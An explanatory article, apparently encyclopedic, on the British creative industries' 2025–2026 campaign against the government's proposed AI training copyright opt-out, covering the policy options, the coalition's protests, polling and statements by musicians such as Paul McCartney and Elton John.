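# The British creative industries' campaign against the AI copyright opt-out, 2025–2026

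## What did the government propose in December 2024?

On 17 December 2024 the Labour government opened a consultation on a plan to change copyright law for artificial intelligence (AI). The plan would have let companies copy books, songs, pictures and articles to train AI models, without asking or paying, unless the owner of the rights had refused in advance. Officials usually call this opt-out system "rights reservation". British musicians, authors, actors, photographers, publishers and newspapers campaigned against it in 2025 and 2026. Ministers favoured the opt-out when they opened the consultation, but on 18 March 2026 they announced that they no longer had a preferred option.

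### Copyright and AI training

Copyright lets the owner of a creative work decide who may copy it. In Britain it dates back to the Statute of Anne of 1710, and the present law is the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. The owner, or rights holder, is often someone other than the creator, such as a publisher or a record company. Anyone else who wants to copy the work normally needs a licence, which is permission on agreed terms, usually for a fee. A single work can have several rights holders. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a pop song, where different people may own the tune and the words, and the recording's producer and performers have separate protection.

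Copyright doesn't protect information itself, so a journalist may repeat the facts in a rival's article as long as she doesn't copy its wording. AI developers rely on this distinction. Google, for instance, told the government that its models store "learned relationships" and are not databases, a description many rights holders reject.

Building an AI model normally involves copying, regardless of the dispute over the finished model. A developer downloads text, often billions of items and often from the open web. Software then removes duplicates, splits the text into small units and converts them into numbers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts a missing or following word, and the training program adjusts the model's internal settings according to how close each prediction was. UK law treats storing a work by any means as copying, so the download is a copy, and the later steps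 may produce more. A developer can therefore infringe copyright before its model generates any text, unless it holds a licence or can rely on a copyright exception (a rule that allows a stated use without the rights holder's permission).

Since 2014, the UK has had one copyright exception aimed at text and data mining (TDM), the computational analysis of works, which in this dispute includes AI training. Section 29A of the 1988 Act lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for such analysis, provided the sole purpose is non-commercial research. For example, a university linguist whose library subscribes to an archive of novels can copy the whole archive and analyse it with software. The archive's owner can't forbid this in the subscription contract, because the Act makes any such term unenforceable. But the linguist must acknowledge her sources where practicable, and she needs the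 copyright owners' permission to pass the copies on or use them for anything else. Section 29A doesn't cover a company that wants to copy the same novels for a commercial chatbot.

Some developers have also cited section 28A, an exception for temporary copies such as those a web browser keeps in its cache. The exception applies only if, among other conditions, the copies have no independent economic significance. In 2024 the government thought it was unclear whether AI training could qualify.

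The courts had not settled this by December 2024, and still had not two years later. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court. Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade publication Press Gazette. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens applies. In November 2025 the judge dismissed Getty's other argument, that the model was itself an infringing copy. Getty's appeal on that question reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

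### Two earlier attempts

Labour's plan was the third in two and a half years. The first, from a Conservative government, went further. *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, a UK government press release of 28 June 2022, announced that anyone with lawful access to copyright material would be able to mine it for any purpose, including AI training. Rights holders could still charge for access, but they would no longer be able to charge extra for mining. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) that they would also have been unable to opt out.

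This plan lasted about seven months. On 17 January 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible, to pause it "immediately", according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. On 1 February the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals", though he admitted under questioning that the formal sign-off across government was still under way. He said the lesson was to "try not to legislate in periods of political turmoil", and that some creators needed "the ability to just opt out". On 2 May Freeman (2023) confirmed the decision in the written answer *Copyright* and promised a code of practice instead, which AI developers and rights holders would work out with the government by the summer.

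The voluntary talks never produced an agreed code of practice, and the government gave up on it on 6 February 2024. Trapova (2024) recounts this in *UK’s short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright*. Labour won the general election that July and took over a problem that neither a broad exception nor the talks had solved.

### The four options

The new consultation ran for ten weeks, until 25 February 2025. Its main document, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set out four options, numbered 0 to 3. To see how they differ, suppose a publisher sells a novel as an ebook, and a British company wants to train a commercial chatbot on the text.

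Under Option 0, the law stays as it is. To copy the novel in the UK, the company needs a licence or must risk relying on an existing exception that a court might not accept. An American competitor that trains in the United States is subject to American law, under which developers argue that such training is "fair use".

Option 1 would require an express licence in every case. The British company would have to strike a deal for the novel or leave it out. So would the American one, if it wanted to offer its chatbot in Britain, since firms serving the UK could not escape the rule by training abroad. (Many of the organisations that later backed Option 1 were asking for something milder, namely the existing law plus a duty on developers to disclose what they had used.)

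Option 2 was a broad copyright exception, close to the abandoned 2022 plan. An AI company could buy an ebook once and copy it into its training data without contacting the publisher, and the author would have no right to refuse. Singapore has a similar rule. But the exception would cover only the copying needed for analysis, so a chatbot that reproduced whole chapters for its users could still infringe copyright.

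Under Option 3, the government's preferred option, the company may also copy the novel, even for commercial purposes, if it has lawful access to it. But once the publisher has reserved its rights in an accepted form, the exception no longer applies and the company needs a licence, as it does today. A song has several owners, and the government proposed that a reservation by any one of them should be enough. A record company could therefore block the use of a track even if the songwriter had not reserved any rights.

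### How the opt-out would have worked

The government wanted rights holders to reserve their rights over online works in a machine-readable form. One method already in wide use is robots.txt, a file that lists the web crawlers a site's owner wants to keep out. More than half of news publishers were using it to block the main AI crawlers. Rights holders can also label the work itself or enter it in a register that developers consult. The government acknowledged that these tools had "significant technical limitations" and proposed to standardise them, by regulation if necessary.

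The UK government illustrated the proposed opt-out in its launch press release, *UK consults on proposals to give creative industries and AI developers clarity*, with a photographer who posts pictures on a blog. Once she reserves her rights there, developers do not use the pictures unless they agree a licence with her. This is a favourable example because the photographer controls both the pictures and the page. The consultation paper left open what developers should do about copies of the same work on other sites where nobody had reserved the rights. It also noted that the power to reserve rights would often lie with a publisher or other company to which the creator had licensed the work. The creator would then have to settle the matter in her contract.

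The other half of the package was transparency, because a rights holder who has opted out can't tell whether a developer has complied unless the developer discloses what it used to train the model. The government suggested that developers might have to name the works or datasets they had used, identify their web crawlers and say what each was for, keep records, and show that they had respected opt-outs. It asked respondents how much detail to require. Ministers were wary of exposing trade secrets and burdening small firms with paperwork.

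Both halves were conditions of the exception, and the government promised that it "would not introduce an exception without them". In their written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024), ministers accepted that the plan depended on "a workable technical system of rights reservation". Their preferred exception therefore relied on tools that did not yet exist in the form they needed.

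The government's proposal followed Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which requires member states to allow text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless rights holders have "expressly reserved" the use. For online material, they can do this by machine-readable means. *The UK government proposes to reinvent the wheel* (2024), a comment published on launch day by the think tank Open Future, pointed out that the directive had passed with British support but that the UK had never implemented Article 4 after Brexit. The proposal also resembled EU law on transparency, as the EU's AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training content. The government hoped to improve on the EU's approach by clarifying what counts as a valid reservation, which had proved uncertain there.

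### Why ministers preferred it

Ministers set three tests for any reform: control and the chance of payment for rights holders, easy and lawful access to material for developers, and more openness about what goes into models. They thought only Option 3 could meet all three. Option 2 failed on control, and they feared it would hold back the creative sectors and doubted it was compatible with Britain's treaty obligations. Option 1 gave rights holders the most, but in the government's view it would make the UK less competitive than the EU or the US, and some of the most capable models might never be released in Britain. If developers stayed away, it might not produce more licences either.

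The paper argued against leaving the law as it was. In its account, developers found UK law unclear, so the leading ones trained elsewhere, where UK copyright did not bind them and British rights holders got neither control nor payment. Small British firms that couldn't afford to train overseas lost out as well. If a clear rule brought training to Britain, developers would at least have to respect the reservations that British rights holders made. Waiting for judges would take years and might settle nothing. There was money at stake on both sides. The paper put the creative industries' gross value added, the standard measure of an industry's contribution to the economy, at £124.8 billion a year, and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could in time raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points annually.

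The weakest part of the case for Option 3 is the claim that the law was unclear. Near the start of the same paper, the UK government wrote that copying works to train AI models "requires a licence" unless an exception applies, which is a fairly plain rule. Many creative organisations said the same. They argued that licensing was already possible, that some companies were already doing it, and that the real problem was finding out who had copied what. The Society of Authors complained that the consultation was creating uncertainty and hurting the market for licences. The point about territory is stronger, and Getty's difficulties in court support it. But it supports Option 3 only if a British exception would draw developers to Britain, and they also consider energy prices, the supply of computing power and how permissive other countries are.

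### Who stood where

Most respondents rejected Option 3, the opt-out, and its critics included much of the AI industry as well as nearly all the organised creative sector. According to the UK government's 2026 account of the responses, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology firms, all wanted the broad exception in Option 2. Google backed a modified Option 3, and some members of the trade body techUK accepted Option 3 as the minimum needed to keep up with the EU. The opt-out also had support outside the industry. *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (Keller, 2025), written for the Open Future Foundation, called the European approach "a sensible balance". The creative organisations that opposed the opt-out included UK Music, the Publishers Association, the British Copyright Council, the News Media Association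 and the Creators' Rights Alliance, and most of them favoured Option 1. Academic opinion varied, though *Copyright and AI* (2025), from the CREATe research centre at the University of Glasgow, judged the opt-out technically difficult to implement. Several AI developers expected so many rights holders to opt out that the exception would be useless to them, while creators expected opting out to be so hard that Option 3 would in practice become Option 2.

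## Who organised the opposition, and how did it campaign?

The organised campaign began on 16 December 2024, a day before the consultation, when trade bodies, unions, publishers and newspaper companies launched the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. They knew that the government was about to publish its plan. The launch announcement listed 38 members, including the Publishers Association, UK Music, the Society of Authors, Getty Images and Mumsnet, a website for parents (Creative Rights in AI Coalition, 2024). Within three days the coalition had rejected the opt-out, according to SiliconANGLE's *UK coalition of creatives rejects government plan on AI copyright exemption* (2024). A year later it had more than 70 members, some of them AI businesses.

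### What the organisers wanted

The Creative Rights in AI Coalition launched with three principles. The first was a market in licences, which it thought could grow only if developers respected copyright and had to answer for breaches. The second was transparency, so that rights holders could find out who had used their work. The third was growth, as the coalition argued that strong copyright would enlarge both the creative and technology industries, and that without it generative AI would run short of good material. Its founding statement compared creative work to electricity, as something technology firms need and should expect to pay for. The comparison isn't exact, because a power station burns fuel for every customer, whereas a developer can copy a novel without leaving less of it for anyone else. The statement makes a better argument when it says that investment in new work will fall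 if nobody pays for the copying.

Its demands later became more specific. In evidence to a House of Lords committee on 2 December 2025, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition asked ministers to rule out any new exception for commercial mining. It also wanted a law making developers disclose which works they trained on and how they scraped works (copied them automatically from websites), and a statement from ministers that any model offered in the UK must comply with UK copyright law, wherever it was trained. The promise on the exception was urgent, but the coalition said that once ministers had given it, they could deal with transparency in a wider AI bill.

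Members agreed about the exception but had different priorities. The News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, asked for little new law. Its chief executive, Owen Meredith, wanted the government to affirm that copyright applied to AI and to add a transparency requirement. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, which represents book and journal publishers, wanted any exception that gave AI firms free access to content "off the table", according to Lovelace's *Ten thousand authors protest AI theft with publication of empty book*. UK Music campaigned mainly for transparency. Its chief executive, Tom Kiehl, told a committee of the UK Parliament that it represented ten organisations from the business and creative sides of music, including the BPI, which represents record labels, and the Musicians' Union. The British Copyright Council, another umbrella body,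 represents associations of creators, publishers and performers.

The unions and other creators' groups spoke for people who often don't own the copyright in what they make. The Society of Authors, a trade union founded in 1884 with over 12,000 members, wanted payment for past copying as well as licences in future. The Creators' Rights Alliance, whose member groups represent more than 500,000 creative workers, had already written to AI companies in August 2024 to say that its members gave no permission for training unless they had specifically agreed a licence. In early 2026, creators' associations published a framework called CLEAR. According to the trade magazine Publishers Weekly, it covered creators' consent, licensing, ethical use of training data, accountability and pay. Listing consent and pay separately from licensing matters to creators because, under a licensing rule alone, the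 money goes to the rights holder, and a freelance writer who has signed away her rights may see none of it.

### Ed Newton-Rex and the statement on AI training

Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer living in the United States, organised several of the best-known protests. His career in AI made it hard to dismiss him as an opponent of the technology. In 2014 he co-founded Jukedeck, an AI music company that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, acquired in 2019, according to The Art Newspaper (2024). He later became an executive at Stability AI, the company that Getty sued. He resigned in 2023 because he objected to its use of copyright works without payment under the American doctrine of "fair use", according to Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*.

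In October 2024 Newton-Rex published a one-sentence statement for creators to sign. The signatories called the unlicensed use of creative works to train AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people behind them, and said it "must not be permitted". They included the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, all five members of Radiohead, the actor Julianne Moore and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA. More than 25,000 people signed within days. The total had passed 31,000 when the British Copyright Council added its name, and Publishers Weekly put it at nearly 50,000 in 2025.

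The statement mentioned no country or law, and it came two months before the British government published its plan. The signatures are therefore evidence of how strongly creators in many countries felt about unlicensed training, but not of how many British creators opposed the opt-out.

### 25 February 2025

The campaign's two largest public actions took place on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. In the first, almost every national daily newspaper wrapped its print edition in the same advertisement, headed "Make It Fair", and ran it on its home page. Regional dailies did the same, and weekly papers followed over the next week. The British Copyright Council counted hundreds of titles in all. The book publisher Pan Macmillan credited the coalition with the launch in its statement of support, *The ‘Make it Fair’ campaign*. The News Media Association supplied the web page that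 the advertisement sent readers to.

The campaigners used the advertisement to ask readers to write to their MPs, and included a QR code linking to a page where they could do so (Maher, 2025, *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition to AI*). They warned that the government wanted to favour "big tech platforms" and let them use British creative content "without our permission or payment". *Make it Fair* (2025), a page from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, reproduces the wording, which doesn't mention the opt-out. Many of the campaigners believed the opt-out wouldn't work, so they may have thought the omission fair. But someone who read only the front page would have mistaken the plan for Option 2, the broad exception that ministers had rejected.

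For the second action, Newton-Rex organised an album, *Is This What We Want?*, and more than 1,000 musicians put their names to it, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and the film composer Hans Zimmer. Its twelve tracks record the background noise of empty studios and performance spaces, though news reports called the album silent. The one-word track titles, read in order, form the sentence "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI ...". Newton-Rex said that empty studios risked "becoming the norm" unless the government changed course. The album reached number 38 in the UK album downloads chart, and its profits went to the charity Help Musicians. A vinyl edition in November 2025 added a nearly silent track by Paul McCartney.

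Broadcasters made the same case with less publicity. A group including the BBC, ITN, Sky and Channel 4 made a joint submission to the consultation opposing the opt-out.

Ministers did not change their plan in response that week. Chris Bryant, the creative industries minister, had told media executives earlier that month that there could be a "win-win" for AI and the creative sector, according to The Media Leader's *UK creative industries call on government to ‘make it fair’* (2025). But Fortune (2025) relayed a Guardian report that hinted at a partial retreat, in which an unnamed source spoke of ways to protect "certain sectors which are particularly important". Such an arrangement would have split the coalition, since some members would presumably have fallen outside the protected sectors.

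### The newspapers as campaigners

The newspapers had a financial interest in the dispute they were covering. They own large archives of articles, and a firm licensing rule would strengthen their position in negotiations with AI companies. Guardian News & Media, DMG Media (which publishes the Daily Mail) and the Financial Times were founding members of the coalition.

On 25 February, newspapers that rarely agree ran editorials against the opt-out. The Sun likened it to leaving the Hatton Garden burglars a note asking them not to touch the gold. The Times warned of "a data Wild West", and the Guardian said ministers had "had their heads turned" by the promise of data centres. Some editors acknowledged their papers' own interest. The editor of the Daily Express told readers he had given up his front page for a cause "designed to protect our industry and its readers". The Daily Star's editor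 warned in a news story that the paper faced "an uncertain future" if the government did not back it. Metro carried the advertisement but published no opinion article on the plan. The Financial Times kept its usual front page, though its policy chief had told Parliament earlier that month that the proposals would be "a huge mistake".

Maher's round-up of the day's coverage contains no editorial in favour of the opt-out. Readers who relied on the national press would have struggled to find the argument for the government's plan, or even a full description of it, on the day the newspapers asked them to lobby against it. This doesn't make the newspapers' reporting wrong, and the government's own paper gave some support to their view that the law was already clear.

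### Authors and the pirated books

In March 2025 many authors gained a more personal grievance when they found their own books in Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate collection of more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. On 20 March The Atlantic, an American magazine, reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had used LibGen to train its Llama 3 model, according to documents from a court case against Meta. The magazine also published a search tool, which authors across the UK used to look for their books. A match showed that LibGen held a pirated copy, but not that Meta had trained on that particular book.

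The Society of Authors wrote an open letter, *Protect authors’ livelihoods from the unlicensed use of their work*, asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to summon Meta's senior executives to Parliament. The union wanted them to answer the allegations in detail, promise to respect authors' copyright, and pay for all past infringements. Ishiguro, Tom Stoppard and Sarah Waters were among the first signatories, and more than 51,000 people added their names online.

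The union also called a day of action. On 3 April authors marched to Meta's office at King's Cross in London, chanting "Meta, Meta, book thieves". Pheby (2025) put their number at about 100 in *Authors hold protest against Meta for 'stealing' work to train AI*, a report for the news agency AFP, while the book website LoveReading counted more than 150. AJ West, the novelist who organised the march, tried to deliver a letter but found the doors locked, so the protesters decided to post it. Meta told the Guardian that its use of information to train models was "consistent with existing law".

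In its notice of the protest, the Society of Authors (2025) presented the LibGen affair as part of the fight over the government's consultation and Make It Fair. The connection was looser, because Option 3 would have covered only works to which a developer had lawful access and so would not have legalised training on a pirate library. The affair better supports the campaign's other demand, for transparency. British authors only learned that Meta might have used their books because other people had sued in America and the court documents had become public. The union also pointed out in its letter that few authors could afford such a case themselves.

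### Lobbying Parliament

From the start, the campaigners asked their supporters to write to MPs. The coalition's launch announcement, published by its member the Association of Online Publishers, included a template letter in which the Creative Rights in AI Coalition (2024) asked the public to oppose "the weakening of creative rights for the benefit of AI firms". Thousands of people had written to their MPs by April 2025, when a debate was held in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber. BPMA's *From Pen To Parliament* (2025), an article from the promotional merchandise trade, credits the Labour MP James Frith with bringing about the debate. He told colleagues that the aim was to shape technological change and that nobody was "resisting" it.

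In May the campaign turned to the government's Data Bill, to which members of the House of Lords were trying to add copyright duties for AI developers. On 7 May, musicians and politicians rallied opposite Parliament while MPs debated the bill. They wanted amendments that would force AI companies to disclose whether they had trained on a creator's work (UK Music, *Creative Industries and Politicians Join Forces at Parliament*, 2025). Giles Martin, a record producer who attended, objected to the opt-out itself, calling it "absolutely crazy" that anyone could take a song unless its writer had asked them not to.

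The reception on 13 May was a quieter event, held inside Parliament. Frith sponsored it, and the British Copyright Council, the News Media Association and the Alliance for IP, a group of intellectual property bodies, hosted it. They asked the government to confirm that it would keep existing copyright law and apply it to AI firms, and to introduce transparency requirements. The British Copyright Council named eight MPs and five peers among the guests. Six of the MPs belonged to Labour, the governing party, so ministers could not treat the complaint as ordinary opposition politics. The guest list also included the technology correspondent of The Times and a Daily Mail reporter who covered copyright. The News Media Association represents both reporters' employers, though reporters attend such events as a routine part of their job.

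### An empty book

The next large protest came ten months later, as ministers approached a legal deadline of 18 March 2026 to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI. On 10 March, the opening day of the London Book Fair, Newton-Rex published *Don't Steal This Book*, the printed counterpart to his album. The paperback contains only the names of nearly 10,000 authors, including Ishiguro, Malorie Blackman, Richard Osman and Philippa Gregory. Publishers displayed 1,000 copies on their stands during the fair, according to OUP's *Emphasizing our expertise and community at London Book Fair 2026* (2026).

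The message on the back cover repeated the album's, with "book theft" in place of "music theft", and again left out the opt-out. It described unlicensed training as theft, which is a moral judgment more than a legal term, since English law treats copyright infringement and theft as separate wrongs. On the *Don't Steal This Book* website, quoted by Mouriquand (2026), the campaign urged ministers to rule out legalisation and said that AI companies should pay for books "like everyone else".

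Many of the publishers who supported the protest were keen to do business with AI companies. Oxford University Press said it wanted to use AI and that negotiated licences were the way to do it. At the same fair, an American publishing executive, Keith Riegert, told a panel that anyone who wasn't "AI literate" was "probably unemployable". Publishers Weekly (2026) called the remark the fair's most divisive moment. Publishers who disagreed about how far to adopt AI could still agree that AI companies should pay for books.

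### What did the public think?

Lovelace, who writes a newsletter about generative AI and strongly supports the campaign, valued the empty book for its publicity. He argued that governments wouldn't stand up to large technology companies without public pressure. The campaigners could cite the consultation responses and opinion polls as evidence of public support.

The campaign worked hard to get its supporters to reply to the government's consultation. Of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form, 88 per cent chose Option 1, which would require licences in all cases, and 3 per cent chose the opt-out. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain, a union, said that creators had spoken "in high numbers and with one voice", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). But the figures cover only those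 who chose to reply. In its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), DSIT, the science and technology department, reported that over 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses used template text from interested organisations. It attributed the result partly to the large number of replies from individual creators and the creative industries.

Opinion polls are a better guide to what the general public thinks, though interested parties paid for most of them. For its launch, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition used a survey by the polling company YouGov and Reset Tech, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of digital platforms. YouGov questioned 2,149 British adults online on 7 and 8 November 2024. According to the coalition, 72 per cent said AI companies should have to pay royalties to the creators of text, audio or video used in training, and 80 per cent said the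 companies should have to make public all the information they had trained on.

A later YouGov survey of 2,221 adults produced a similar result, with 67 per cent wanting to make companies pay for what they had used from content creators and 9 per cent not. Cambridge University Press & Assessment commissioned it, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. The press's managing director, Mandy Hill, was also president of the Publishers Association.

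The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, commissioned its own poll from Freshwater Strategy and published the results in February 2026. CCIA's press release, *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), reports that supporters of letting AI models "learn from publicly available online content" outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points, and by 37 points among people who used AI. The release gives no sample size.

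Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the wording. The publisher's question was about paying for what companies "have used", which encourages people to agree. The other question used "learn" and "publicly available", which make training sound like reading, and didn't mention payment. The same person could agree with both. None of these questions described an exception with a right to refuse, so the polls don't show what the public thought of the government's proposal.

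YouGov also asked a question of its own on two dates. For *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024), it asked 5,406 adults on 18 October 2024 about scraping content from publishers and artists. The question described scraping as extracting their work to teach AI models "how to create similar content", a description that many developers would reject. YouGov asked 9,816 adults the same question on 7 March 2026, after the newspaper wraps, the album and the march on Meta. The most common answer drew 44 per cent both times, and no answer's share moved by more than four points, so the results don't show that the campaign changed many minds. In the November 2024 poll, most people already thought AI companies should pay, which may be one reason opinion moved so little.

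## What did Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa say and do?

Paul McCartney of the Beatles and the singer Elton John repeatedly spoke out against the government's plan. Both said they were worried mainly about young musicians. Dua Lipa, a much younger pop singer, signed two open letters but seems to have made no public statement of her own.

### Paul McCartney

McCartney first intervened a week before the consultation opened. In a statement that the Guardian carried on 10 December 2024, he warned that AI "could just take over". He was concerned about young composers and writers, for whom this work might be the only way to earn a living, and said it would be "a very sad thing indeed" if AI put an end to it. He made no specific demand at this stage. The fan site The Paul McCartney Project gives the full wording in *Paul McCartney issues a statement regarding the risks AI poses* (2024).

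McCartney's main intervention was an interview for the BBC's Sunday politics programme, broadcast on 26 January 2025. According to the BBC's *Paul McCartney*, a preview of the interview, he described young people who "write a beautiful song, and they don't own it", so "anyone who wants can just rip it off". He told ministers, "We're the people, you're the government! You're supposed to protect us." He said that if they were putting through a bill, they should make sure it protected creative artists.

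These remarks don't quite fit the government's plan. The opt-out was proposed in a consultation paper, not a bill, and it would not have changed who owned a song. McCartney's fear makes more sense as a prediction that young songwriters who couldn't make the opt-out work would be unable to stop AI companies from copying their songs, even though they still owned them. The government replied that its plan would give creators "real control".

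McCartney did not object to AI itself. In 2023 he and Ringo Starr had finished a Beatles song, *Now and Then*, using AI to extract John Lennon's voice from an old demo tape. "I think AI is great," he told the BBC, as long as it didn't "rip creative people off".

McCartney also gave a recording of an empty studio to the organisers of *Is This What We Want?*, the silent protest album, as a bonus track for the vinyl edition. *Paul joins music industry protest against AI with silent song release* (2025), a notice on his website, announced the track on 17 November 2025 and gave the release date as 8 December. The digital album was nine months old by then, and his involvement gave the organisers a reason to publicise it again.

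### Elton John

The Sunday Times ran an interview with John on the day the BBC broadcast one with McCartney. John said the plan would let AI companies "ride roughshod over the traditional copyright laws that protect artists' livelihoods". In the passage MusicRadar quoted, he predicted that technology companies would use artists' work to "create competing music", which would "dilute and threaten young artists' earnings even further". He also backed amendments to the Data Bill that the House of Lords was about to vote on, according to a Guardian report that Currier (2025) excerpted on his ethics blog.

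In February, Elton John made a statement to the Daily Mail in support of a campaign that the television producer Simon Cowell had also joined. LBC's *Sir Elton John and Simon Cowell call for creative talent* reports his main point, that Britain had built its creative industries on copyright and the exception "would give it all away. For nothing." His claim about the exception was accurate only for works whose owners had not reserved their rights.

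John made his best-known remarks on 18 May 2025, in an interview for the same BBC programme, four days after MPs rejected a Lords amendment that would have made AI companies disclose what they trained on. He called the government "absolute losers" and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, "a bit of a moron", and said the prime minister, Keir Starmer, needed to "wise up". He said ministers would be "committing theft, thievery on a high scale" if they let AI firms use artists' work without paying. He said he was ready to take them to court and would "fight it all the way". The BBC's *Elton John brands government 'absolute losers' over AI copyright plans* doesn't explain what legal claim he had in mind.

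The interview mixed up two disputes. MPs had voted down a duty of disclosure but had not voted on the opt-out. A viewer could easily have concluded that MPs had just approved the free use of artists' work.

John was more conciliatory on 4 June, when the American music magazine Billboard gave him its Creators' Champion Award. In a speech and an Instagram post, he said that he was "not anti AI" and "not against Labour", and that he wanted to work with the government. He had headlined a Labour rally in the last week of the 2024 election campaign, according to The Spectator Australia's *Elton John* (2025). But he also promised that "we will not back down". He wanted the Data Bill to include transparency and a rule that copyright "must have an artist's full permission", according to LBC's *Elton John says ‘we will not back down’ in awards speech*.

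That second demand goes further than copyright law, which requires only the rights holder's permission. A label could license a singer's catalogue to an AI developer without asking her, unless her contract said otherwise. If John meant what he said about artists keeping control of their work, the label's permission alone can't have satisfied him.

Elton John has since repeated the demand abroad. In a recorded message shown at the Aria music awards in Sydney on 18 November 2026, he told the Australian government, "Don't let AI use any Australian artist's work without full permission." Australian ministers had ruled out an exception for text and data mining a year earlier, but leaked slides had since shown that the government was considering an opt-out (Stan, 2026, *Elton John urges Australia to protect artists from AI*).

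### Dua Lipa

Lipa signed a letter to The Times in February 2025 and a letter to Starmer in May. Her father, Dukagjin Lipa, also signed the May letter. John and McCartney both signed a third letter, sent in September, but Dua Lipa's name is not on it.

The BBC's report on the May letter, *Elton John and Dua Lipa seek protection from AI*, has a photograph of Dua Lipa at the top but doesn't quote her, although it includes comments from another signatory, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. Lipa's signatures show that she supported what the letters asked for, but not how important the issue was to her or whether she shared John's opinion of the government.

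### The joint letters

The Times printed the first letter on 25 February 2025, the day of the newspaper wraps and the silent album. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa were among its 34 signatories, along with Ed Sheeran, Sting and the playwright Tom Stoppard. The Beatles Bible's *Paul McCartney co-signs letter demanding creative copyright against AI* (2025) reprints it in full. The signatories called the government's proposal "a wholesale giveaway of rights and income" to big technology companies. They asked ministers to accept the amendments that Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, had introduced to the Data Bill. Like the newspapers that morning, they did not mention the opt-out, and they wrote of a plan to "exempt Silicon Valley" from copyright.

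The letter to Starmer was much bigger, with more than 400 people and organisations signing. It appeared just before the Lords voted on a new Kidron amendment on 12 May. The BBC described the signatories as "British musicians, writers and artists", but the full list, in InPublishing's *The creative industry writes to the Prime Minister*, also includes Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music, and the heads of Sony's and Warner's British record businesses. The editor of the Mail newspapers, the chief executive of the Financial Times, the Royal Shakespeare Company, several unions and a few people from technology firms signed too.

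About fifty of the names were listed under music. The longest section covered writing, theatre and film, and included Hugh Grant, Ian McKellen and dozens of people whom few newspaper readers would recognise. The letter therefore represented many people besides celebrities, as well as large companies that expected to sell licences.

The signatories wanted Starmer to back Kidron's amendment, which would make AI firms tell copyright owners which individual works they had used. They argued that this would "spur a dynamic licensing market", and ended with "Our work is not yours to give away." They again didn't mention the opt-out, but this time it mattered less because they were asking only for transparency, a smaller demand than John's. A company could comply by listing the songs it had copied, and the songs' owners would still have to negotiate with it or sue.

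A government spokesperson answered that ministers would not consider any changes "unless we are completely satisfied they work for creators". The government also pointed to its promised report and economic assessment. This reassurance concerned a future exception, but the signatories had asked for help enforcing existing law.

The letter had opponents outside government. Julia Willemyns, co-founder of the think tank Centre for British Progress, told the BBC that the measures it sought would "do nothing to stop foreign firms" from using British work and would drive AI development abroad. She was right that British copyright law doesn't govern training in other countries. But Parliament could write a disclosure duty that applied to foreign firms selling their models in Britain.

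On 12 May The Entrepreneurs Network (2025), a think tank, published a rival letter to Kyle from AI founders, investors and academics, including Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords who had founded the health technology company Oxehealth. They asked the government to oppose the amendments because peers had tabled them before officials could review the consultation responses. "Hurried decision making of this kind", they wrote, would not produce a lasting solution for British AI businesses. The complaint about timing was reasonable, but it was less convincing as an objection to disclosure itself, since the government had included transparency in its own plan.

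John and McCartney signed the third letter on 15 September 2025, with Mick Jagger, Annie Lennox, about forty other creators, and a similar number of organisations and executives. By then the Data Bill had become law without the disclosure duty. In the letter, which the online publishers' association AOP (2025) posted on its website, the signatories now based their case on human rights. They cited a 1966 international covenant that protects an author's "moral and material interests", and the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions in the European Convention on Human Rights. They asked Starmer to explain why the government would take no steps to make existing copyright law enforceable.

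The human rights argument was new but had weaknesses. The European right allows exceptions in the public interest, as the signatories' own quotation showed. They also quoted ministers as saying that AI companies had usually taken the content "from other territories". If so, much of the copying happened where British copyright law doesn't apply, and it's harder to blame the British government for failing to enforce it. The signatories made a stronger case when they complained that ministers had blocked the transparency rules that would help owners find out about the copying.

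### Did rich stars have the least to lose?

John raised this objection himself in the BBC interview, when he imagined the government looking at the Lords vote and thinking, "well the old people ... like me can afford it". The argument doesn't appear in the official replies to him, and he may have been answering something he had heard in private or expected to hear.

Neither Elton John nor McCartney needs the money. Both can pay lawyers, and companies with large legal departments look after their recordings. A songwriter at the start of her career has none of this, and even a small loss of income might stop her from carrying on.

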